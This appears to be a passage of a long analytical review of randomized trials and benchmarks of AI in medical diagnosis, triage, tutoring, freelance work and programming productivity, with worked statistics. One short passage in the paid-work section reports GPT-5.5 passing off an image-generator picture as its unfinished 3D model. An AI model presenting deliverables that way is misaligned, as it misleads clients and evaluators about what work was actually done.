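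A more serious limitation is that every patient in the test was seriously ill, so the test couldn't measure how often the system would wrongly diagnose a rare disease in someone with a cold. The researchers acknowledge this, and also ask whether to compare a model with such broad knowledge to one doctor or a whole hospital team. Their result supports the narrower claim that the system diagnoses hard published cases better than generalists working from memory.

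### People using chatbots

Patients seldom describe their illness as neatly as a medical journal does. Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested what happens when ordinary people describe an illness to a chatbot, in a randomized trial published in Nature Medicine in February. The researchers wrote ten medical scenarios with the help of doctors and assigned 1,298 British adults to one of four groups. Three groups used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the fourth used whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

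The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models:

| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Less than 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Less than 44.2% |

The people with chatbots did no better than the fourth group on either task. Reuters reported this result under the headline *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026). Users often left out important details, and the models sometimes mixed good suggestions with bad ones.

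The two rows show different problems. The models alone nearly always identified what might be wrong, but about 60 percentage points of that accuracy was lost in conversations with people. Choosing what to do was hard even for the models alone, so a perfect conversation would have raised people's score to 56% at most. For someone with chest pain, choosing what to do is the more important task.

Bean and colleagues also had models play the patients, and these simulated conversations didn't predict where real people would go wrong. This raises doubts about how well HealthBench predicts performance with real patients, since models wrote most of its conversations. The trial's main weakness is that the participants weren't ill. Someone in pain might describe the symptoms more fully than a volunteer working from a script, or might be too frightened to do so.

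### ChatGPT Health and urgent cases

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. A month later, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues in New York published what Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) calls the first independent safety evaluation of it. They gave the chatbot 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variations, and collected 960 answers. Three physicians independently rated the urgency of each case on a four-level scale.

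According to *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, an article from the American Academy of Family Physicians, ChatGPT Health did well on cases at the two middle levels of urgency. But it rated 52% of the emergencies as less urgent than they were, and 65% of the non-urgent cases as more urgent than they were. It recognized strokes and severe allergic reactions, but told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, to get checked within 24 to 48 hours.

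The study's abstract, which Medical Brief reprints, is confusing because it mentions failures at the extremes alongside figures of 35% for non-urgent cases and 48% for emergencies. Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) presents these figures as error rates. They must be the shares the system got right, since 35% and 65% add up to 100%, as do 48% and 52%.

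When a description played down the symptoms, the odds of a less urgent recommendation were 11.7 times as high. If 10% of recommendations would otherwise have been not urgent enough, that would raise the share to about 57%. The researchers found no significant effect of the patient's race or gender.

The 960 answers come from 60 cases. If the four levels were equally common, 15 of the cases were emergencies, and a different 15 could have given a noticeably different percentage. Because clinicians wrote the descriptions, the test also leaves out the confusion shown by real users in the Oxford trial. OpenAI said it welcomes independent research, according to The Gentle Light's *ChatGPT Health misses many medical emergencies, study finds*.

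### AI Consult in Kenya

Penda Health runs low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a year's internship and work without a doctor beside them. Penda built a tool called AI Consult that sends clinicians' notes to GPT-4o as they type. A green mark means the model found no problem, a yellow one comes with advice, and the clinician must acknowledge a red alert before continuing.

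*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a first study by Penda and OpenAI of an AI decision support tool for clinicians. A later trial tested whether patients did better when clinicians had the tool. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published its results in Nature Medicine this summer as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Both studies chose at random which clinicians got the tool.

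| | First study | Later trial |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | January 30 to April 18, 2025 | April 22 to July 16, 2025 |
| Size | 39,849 visits, 106 clinicians, 15 clinics | 9,691 patients, 103 clinicians, 16 clinics |
| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, May 2025 release |
| Funder | OpenAI, which also helped analyze the data | Gates Foundation |
| Main outcome | Errors that physicians found in the notes | Treatment failure within 14 days |
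| Encouragement to use the tool | Coaching, feedback and recognition | Nothing extra |
| Result | 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors | No significant difference |

OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool, but had no part in designing or analyzing the later trial. Two of that trial's researchers hold stock options in Penda.

#### From percentages to visits

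OpenAI publicized the reductions of 16% and 13%. A relative reduction means little without the error rate it starts from:

errors avoided per 1,000 visits = 1,000 × error rate without the tool × relative reduction

Without AI Consult, physicians found a diagnostic error in about 34.5% of visits, so the tool avoided about 1,000 × 0.345 × 0.16 ≈ 55 errors per 1,000 visits. That is one for every 18 visits. The other rows in this table, also calculated from the study's results, work the same way:

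| Kind of error | Visits with an error, per 1,000, without the tool | With the tool | Avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 278 | 190 | 88 |
| Ordering tests | 349 | 313 | 36 |
| Diagnosis | 345 | 290 | 55 |
| Treatment | 568 | 496 | 72 |

With an initial error rate of 2%, the same 16% reduction would have avoided only about three errors per 1,000 visits. The estimates are also fairly rough. The 95% confidence interval for diagnosis runs from a 7% to a 24% reduction, or about 24 to 84 avoided errors per 1,000 visits.

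OpenAI recruited 108 physicians to find these errors in a random sample of 5,666 visits, without telling them which clinicians had the tool. Pairs of physicians agreed only weakly on whether a visit contained an error, scoring between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement usually makes a real effect look smaller, so it probably didn't create this one, but a bias toward thorough notes could have. By the end of the study, a typical note was about 600 characters long in the AI group and 490 in the other, and clinicians who write more can look more careful even if they treat patients the same way.

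Korom and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 check the notes for errors, as the physicians had. Its ratings showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 12.7% in the physicians' ratings. They suggest that a model may rate notes more favorably when another model has influenced them, which is also a reason to be cautious about benchmarks graded by a model.

#### What happened to the patients

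In the first study, 3.8% of the AI group's patients said about a week later that they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients. This difference of five people per 1,000 could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients never answered the follow-up call.

The later trial followed up nearly everyone. Treatment failure included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjusting for the clinic and the clinician, however, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (95% confidence interval, 45% lower to 8% higher).

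The adjustment reverses the direction of the result because the two groups saw patients in different places. At one clinic, the AI group saw 329 of the trial's patients and the control group saw 24, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. If failures were more common at the clinics where the AI group saw most of the patients, the raw percentages make the tool look worse than it is. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that wasn't statistically significant. That fairly describes the adjusted estimate, but readers would be unlikely to guess that the AI group had slightly more failures before adjustment.

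The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. Detecting a 23% reduction would take roughly 40,000 patients, based on the usual sample-size formula and the trial's own allowance for patients who share a clinician. Rarer outcomes such as hospitalization and death would require more than 100,000, according to the paper. The trial's results make a large benefit unlikely but don't rule out a small one. The plausible effects range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

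#### Why better notes may not mean healthier patients

AI Consult also improved the notes in the later trial. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits and were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the tool. Patients could still be no better off, for several reasons.

Most patients get well even if their treatment contains an error. In the first study, 568 of every 1,000 visits without the tool contained a treatment error, but only about 43 of every 1,000 patients said they weren't feeling better. If the patients who answered the phone were typical, more than nine in ten patients with a treatment error still improved, even if all 43 had been treated wrongly. Alastair Denniston, one of the later trial's researchers, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary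 care trial* that much of primary care deals with conditions that clear up without much treatment.

A better note also doesn't guarantee better care. The software in the later trial let clinicians copy parts of the model's advice into the record, so a note could improve more than the treatment did. The researchers found no significant difference in whether feverish patients got the right antibiotics, or in how clinicians treated high blood pressure and malnutrition. But antibiotic spending was about 15 cents lower per patient, while running the model cost 4 cents.

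Some benefits would take longer than 14 days to appear. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR about a four-month-old with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold until AI Consult prompted her to check his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. If she had sent him home, his fever might well have been gone two weeks later, and his case would not have counted as a treatment failure in the trial.

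Patients' reports can even make better care look worse. In the first study, patients whose clinicians prescribed inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who got only appropriate ones (12.3%). Presumably some people with a virus want antibiotics and look elsewhere if they don't get them. If so, a tool that stopped needless prescriptions could make patients look less satisfied.

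### Would newer models do better?

Developers have since improved the models and products in these studies, or could improve them. GPT-4o was about a year old when both Kenyan studies took place, and the later trial's results appeared a year after its last patient enrolled. Korom and colleagues, several of whom work at OpenAI, point out that stronger models weren't available when their study began. Agweyu and colleagues also expect newer versions to do better, and describe their findings as a "temporal benchmark rather than a fixed estimate of capability".

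Newer models score higher on health benchmarks. In *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*, OpenAI describes how it uses HealthBench and HealthBench Professional to measure its progress. But some of that progress may be skill at taking tests. Tobey and colleagues cite a 2025 study from Microsoft's research division in which six leading models often answered medical questions correctly even after the researchers removed the images the questions were about.

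In the Oxford trial, the models alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time, so a newer model could improve on that by only about five percentage points. To help users more, it would have to draw the important details out of them and give advice that is hard to misread. Newer models may be better at this, but a higher score on written cases doesn't prove it. ChatGPT Health, released well after the models in the Oxford trial, still missed half of the emergencies in a separate test. The two tests used different cases, so the results don't show whether it improved on GPT-4o.

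A better model might not have changed much in Kenya either. In the later trial, the expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and found the advice entirely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 19.5% of cases, and the panel thought their decision to follow or ignore it was justified in 28.4%. A newer model could reduce the 4% of alerts that the panel considered unsafe or inappropriate and might catch problems that GPT-4o missed, but it wouldn't make clinicians act on the alerts.

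Coaching clinicians might make the tool more effective. In the first month of the earlier study, before Penda started coaching, the tool reduced treatment errors by 4.3%, compared with 12.7% afterward. The model was the same throughout, but coaching may not explain the whole difference, because Penda was also repairing the software during that month and the confidence intervals overlap. Penda had also found that speed mattered more than extra reasoning, because advice is useless if it arrives after the patient has left for the pharmacy. The model with the highest benchmark score may therefore be too slow for a clinic.

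Repeating the Kenyan trial with a current model would take months and tens of thousands of patients. The Oxford trial would be much easier to repeat, since it needs only ten written scenarios and about 1,300 volunteers, with no patients to follow up.

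## Trials in teaching and work

Clinicians in the later Kenyan trial fully followed only about a fifth of their tool's red alerts. Students can ignore an AI tutor just as easily, which matters a great deal in three randomized trials from 2026 with seemingly contradictory results. Mathematics scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations in Sierra Leone and by 0.06 to 0.08 in Tennessee, while grades at a university in Maryland fell by 0.37.

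### Sierra Leone: lessons planned around the tutor

Google ran the first trial on its own product, Gemini's Guided Learning feature, which mostly asks students questions instead of giving them answers. According to Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), the trial enrolled 1,763 students in 48 classrooms at 12 junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly assigned half of the classrooms to use Gemini in two of their four weekly mathematics lessons, for a total of 12 hours over eight weeks. The country's education ministry supported the trial, according to Ghahramani's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (2026).

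Teachers planned each Gemini lesson and introduced its goals. Students then worked with Gemini in pairs before the teacher led a class discussion. The comparison classes continued with standard lessons, though their teachers had received the same one-day training. Google hired an outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, to write and give the tests. The firm scored them without knowing which classes had used Gemini, which is a good safeguard when a company tests its own product.

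The Gemini classes gained 0.258 standard deviations more than the others. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of that size would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The 95% confidence interval, from 0.027 to 0.488, corresponds to a move to between the 51st and 69th percentiles. The interval is wide largely because each group had only 24 classrooms.

Google and Fab AI also equate the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra learning. This conversion assumes that students in poorer countries typically gain only 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations a year, and it makes the result sound much more impressive than ten percentiles. For a study in Arizona, the research organization Accelerate equated 0.11 standard deviations with about three months of learning (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). At that rate, the gain in Sierra Leone would be about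 seven months.

Students who were already good at mathematics benefited most. The estimated gain was about 0.45 for a student who started one standard deviation above average, but only about 0.06 for one who started one standard deviation below. Google and Fab AI acknowledge that this would widen the gap between students, which they want to narrow.

The trial measured the combined effect of Gemini, devices, pair work and planned lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the lesson plan. According to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, 1,637 students took the final test, but only 1,423 are in the panel of students with scores from both tests. The data are not public, so outsiders can't check whether the missing students affect the result.

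### Tennessee: a tutor that students seldom asked

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial of Khanmigo, the AI tutor in Khan Academy's practice software. A private foundation, two Canadian research councils and J-PAL funded the trial. Khan Academy gave technical guidance and supplied usage data, but its founder writes in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* that the organization did not design or run the study.

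The students were below grade level and already attended daily remedial mathematics sessions. In each of 18 middle schools, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo in those sessions. The other grades continued their usual remedial work, which in 14 of the schools included practice software without an AI tutor, so the trial mostly compared one program with another.

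The outcome was the district's regular mathematics test. Being assigned to the program raised scores by about 0.06 standard deviations per school year over the whole trial, and by 0.08 in the second year. Only the second-year result was significant at the 5% level. The researchers had also registered the state exam as a main outcome, but those results were not ready when the paper came out in August.

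Sal Khan, the founder, prefers a third figure from the paper, 0.14, which estimates the effect of a full year of active participation. It comes from dividing 0.084 by 0.61, because on average only 61% of the assigned students were still in remedial sessions during the second year. This is a reasonable estimate for a student who stays in the program, though it is too high if students who left early kept some of the benefit. A district deciding whether to assign the program should use 0.08. The program costs roughly $15 per student per year, so even an effect of that size could be very good value.

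It is much less clear that the AI tutor produced the gain. The researchers estimate a gain of 0.0072 standard deviations per hour of practice. An earlier study of Khan Academy without Khanmigo found 0.0047 on average and 0.0086 in the classrooms that used their practice time best. The new estimate is about what one would expect from well-supervised practice alone.

Usage records from the second year suggest why. Although 96% of students tried Khanmigo at least once, the typical student wrote to it on only a third of practice days and in 17% of the exercise sessions that included a mistake. Of the messages students sent, 39.4% were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, 24.2% were clicks on suggested prompts, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open by default, but the share of sessions with a message didn't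 detectably change. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the tutor was ready for any keen student, then added, "The issue is that most students don't use it that way."

Isolating the tutor's effect requires giving both groups the same software and turning on the AI for only one. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* describes such an experiment with more than 6,000 students in the same district. Students with AI help attempted fewer questions but answered more of them correctly. Oreopoulos and Low describe the effect on a short test a week later as positive but small and imprecise.

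### Maryland: lower grades, but hardly any use

The University of Maryland built a study assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and its provost asked for a trial before offering the tool to all 40,000 students. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports the results. The provost is one of the ten authors. In fall 2025, 15 randomly chosen instructors out of 30 added the assistant to their course pages. The other 15 taught the same or similar courses without it, though their students could still use ChatGPT or any other AI tool on their own.

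The main outcome was the final course grade. Among sections of the same course, grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with the assistant. Across all courses, they were 0.29 standard deviations lower, which is not significant at the 5% level. The October working paper, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, gives only the 0.37 figure in its abstract. Students with access also participated much less in online course activities, such as discussions and quizzes.

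But only about 15% of the students with access opened the assistant, and about 40% of those had just one session. If the whole effect came from these users, and usage was the same in the matched sections, their grades must have fallen by about 2.5 standard deviations (0.37 / 0.15). That would take a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 1%, which is not believable for a tool that many of them opened once.

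Something else must therefore explain most of the difference. Instructors knew which group they were in, so they may have taught or graded differently. The difference may also be due to chance. If some instructors are tougher than others, and their average grades vary with a standard deviation of 0.4, two random groups of 15 will typically differ by about 0.15 (0.4 × √(2/15)). The matched sections are a smaller sample, so chance could have a larger effect there.

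Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, goes further and argues that one could reasonably dismiss the findings because so few students used the tool. He adds that only two instructors ended the term with the assistant in tutoring mode, which guides students to an answer instead of giving it to them as the default mode does. The provost told Inside Higher Ed that "we don't have clear findings from the study," and Palmer (2026) reports there, in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, that the wider launch is on hold. Pausing the launch seems right, but the trial is poor evidence that AI tutoring lowers grades.

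### How all three results can be right

| | Google and Fab AI | Oreopoulos and Low | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,763, ages 13 and up | Middle schoolers below grade level | 2,379 undergraduates |
| What the AI group got | Teacher-led lessons with Gemini | Scheduled practice, with a tutor one click away | An optional assistant on the course page |
| What the comparison group got | Standard lessons | Usual remedial work, often with other software | The same or similar courses without the assistant |
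| Use | About 15 hours on average | Messages on a third of practice days (median) | 15% of students opened it at least once |
| Outcome | Test by an outside firm | District test | Final course grade |
| Effect (standard deviations) | +0.26 in eight weeks | +0.06 to +0.08 per school year | −0.37 in matched sections, −0.29 overall |

The trials differed in how much choice students had about using the tools. In Sierra Leone, the teacher decided when the whole class would use Gemini, and 69% of the students reached the 12 hours that Google had asked for. In Tennessee, students had to do the practice but didn't have to talk to the tutor. In Maryland, students could ignore the assistant entirely, and most did. These results are compatible, because each estimates what happens when a school offers a tool in one way to one group of students.

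The effect sizes aren't on quite the same scale either. A test that closely follows the lessons, as in Sierra Leone, usually shows larger gains than a broad test like the one in Tennessee. A course grade also depends on attendance, assignments and the instructor's standards.

Another trial supports the idea that how instructors use AI matters. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), instructors designed how AI was used in their own classes, and scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59). The researchers measured learning mostly with supervised pen-and-paper exams, on which students couldn't get the AI to answer for them. This trial and the Maryland one, each read alone, would lead a university to opposite and probably wrong conclusions about AI.

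AI can also help teachers without helping students. In a randomized trial described in FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds*, students felt less motivated when their teachers had an AI assistant. Students of initially weaker teachers also scored lower on final exams. Barshay (2026) summarizes the trade-off in the title of a column on AI in teaching, *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*. A survey of the teachers' working hours would not have shown the harm to students.

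### Two tests of paid work

Claims about how well AI does professional work often rest on tests in which it does a professional's task and people judge the result. The best known is OpenAI's GDPval, which has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the American economy. OpenAI has published 220 of them (Arora, 2025, *GDPVAL*). Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals from the same field compare the AI's work with a human's without knowing which is which. The score is the share of comparisons in which the AI wins or ties.

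When OpenAI released GDPval in 2025, the top model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, as TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* reported. It counts in the benchmark's favor that a competitor's model beat OpenAI's own. OpenAI reported scores of 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 84.9% for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. But when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it listed several other tests of professional work and no GDPval score.

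The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale Labs built the Remote Labor Index from actual freelance jobs. The index is independent of the developers whose models it tests most often, although Meta owns a large stake in Scale Labs' parent company. It contains 240 projects, worth $144,000 in total, from 358 freelancers, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The AI gets the client's instructions and files. Human evaluators compare its work with what a paid professional delivered and judge whether a client would accept the AI's version.

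The most recent results, from this summer, are in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*:

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | Professionals in 44 occupations | 358 freelancers |
| Typical work | Documents, spreadsheets, presentations | 3D models, architecture, video, audio, web apps |
| Graders | Professionals from the same occupation | Trained human evaluators |
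| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Not in OpenAI's results above | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Not in OpenAI's results above | 15.8% |

GPT-5.5 scores 84.9% on GDPval and 6.3% on the freelance projects, though both scores are roughly the share of tasks on which the AI did at least as well as a professional. Most of the gap must come from the choice of tasks. GDPval's tasks can mostly be done by writing or calculating, while many of the freelance projects require an agent to operate design software and look critically at the result. A headline that AI "matches professionals" on 85% of tasks, or fails at 94% of them, therefore applies only to the tasks in that benchmark.

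Fable 5's score of 15.8% means about 38 of 240 projects were accepted. The Decoder gives 16.1%, but the difference is well within the standard error of about 2.4 points. Part of Fable 5's lead may come from its larger budget, which was $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other two new models. If it had spent the full $150 every time, each accepted project would have cost about $950 (150 / 0.158), while the freelancers' projects were worth $600 on average. The actual cost was lower because many attempts didn't reach the limit, but a client would also have to review about five failures for every success.

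The work can be hard to check. For an architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator. The picture was supposed to show its 3D model, which was crude and unfinished, but only someone who opened the 3D file would notice. When the Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human graders with an AI agent, the agent accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had accepted 6.3%. The agent still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so an automated grader may be good enough for tracking progress.

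The freelance projects also show that a model with a 16-hour time horizon in programming doesn't have a 16-hour horizon in freelance work generally. On METR's software tasks, models fail more often as the work takes people longer, but on the Remote Labor Index, success doesn't fall with the length of the project. Models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, yet they fail at transcribing a short piece of music.

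Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, still expect higher scores on either test to mean more useful models, but they warn that the tasks are too self-contained to show that AI can do a whole job. For each task, someone has already decided what the client wants and collected the files. Neither test measures whether a person with AI gets more done than a person without it.

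### METR's trials with programmers

In 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for years. METR then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading models at the time.

The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterward they believed it had made them 20% faster. Tasks actually took them 19% longer when they could use it (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The measured slowdown is now mainly of historical interest, because the study used models far behind today's and developers who knew their code unusually well. The finding about self-reports is still relevant, because people who had just done the work were wrong about even the direction of the effect. Waiting for an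 AI to write code may feel easier than writing it, and people easily assume that a task that took less effort also took less time.

METR began a larger study later that year and published the results in February 2026. The ten developers who returned from the first study were now about 18% faster with AI (between 38% faster and 9% slower). The 47 new developers were about 4% faster (between 15% faster and 9% slower). METR considered these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

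For example, a developer might have ten tasks that each take four hours without AI. AI cuts the time to one hour on five of them and makes no difference on the other five. Using AI for everything would save 15 of the 40 hours, or 37.5%. But if the developer submits only the five tasks that AI doesn't help with, the trial will find no benefit. Randomization doesn't solve this, because it happens after the developer has chosen the tasks. METR also found it hard to measure the time per task when developers had several agents working at once.

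METR therefore decided to redesign the experiment. The tasks that developers withheld are evidence that they value AI, but not of how much time it saves them. The first study also gave reason to distrust developers' own estimates of the time saved.

### More code than products

Companies can avoid the problem of withheld tasks by looking at everything their programmers produce. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it is added to the product. The share of changes that the firm later reversed didn't rise.

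This is better evidence than a survey, and the steady reversal rate makes it unlikely that the developers just added a lot of broken code. But the number of pull requests becomes a less reliable measure of developers' work when their firm orders them to double it. A developer can split one change into two, or fix small things that nobody needed fixed, and the firm would have no reason to reverse either. The number also leaves out the time colleagues spend reviewing the pull requests, which the paper's title suggests is now the bottleneck.

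Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, without a matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

These figures can all be right, because writing code is only part of making software. If coding takes up a share s of the work on a release, and AI makes coding k times as fast while everything else takes as long as before, the number of releases is multiplied by:

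1 / (1 − s + s / k)

An increase of 180% means that k is 2.8. With s at 36%, the formula gives 1.30, or 30% more releases. Even if coding took no time, the firm would produce only 56% more (1 / 0.64 ≈ 1.56), because the designing, reviewing and testing would remain. The 36% is the value that fits the two results; the researchers did not measure it. The explanation could be different. For instance, each release may now contain more changes, in which case counting releases would understate the benefit.

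Downloads measure whether people want the software. Someone who needs one calendar app won't install two just because developers have made twice as many. Programmers may therefore be more productive even if downloads grow slowly, but slow growth is a reason to doubt that the public benefits in proportion to the extra code.

### What a productivity claim has to measure

Productivity is output divided by what it took to produce it. For a claim about labor productivity, this means:

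finished work of the same quality / hours spent by everyone involved

Productivity is the amount of finished work that someone has accepted, divided by the hours people spent on it, including the time to specify, check and repair it. Self-reported time savings are an unreliable estimate of those hours and usually leave out the time of reviewers and managers. Activity counts, such as pull requests, measure an intermediate step rather than finished work. A claim about cost must also include what the AI cost.

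Launch posts seldom provide comparable evidence. The GPT-6 Astra post mentions "significant efficiency gains in real knowledge-work tasks", but bases this on the simulated comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, which involves no human working hours.

A company could test the larger claim by randomly assigning whole teams to use the AI for a few months. Developers couldn't hold back tasks, because everything the team finished would count, and reviewers' hours would be included if the reviewers were on the team. But there are far fewer teams than tasks. A firm with 800 developers in teams of eight has 100 teams, or 50 in each group. By the sample-size rule for trials, a trial of that size would probably detect a difference of about 0.57 standard deviations (√(16 / 50)), which is a gain of about 23% if team output typically varies by 40% around the average. It would easily confirm a doubling of finished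 work and probably detect a 30% increase, but it could miss a 10% gain, which might still be worth paying for.
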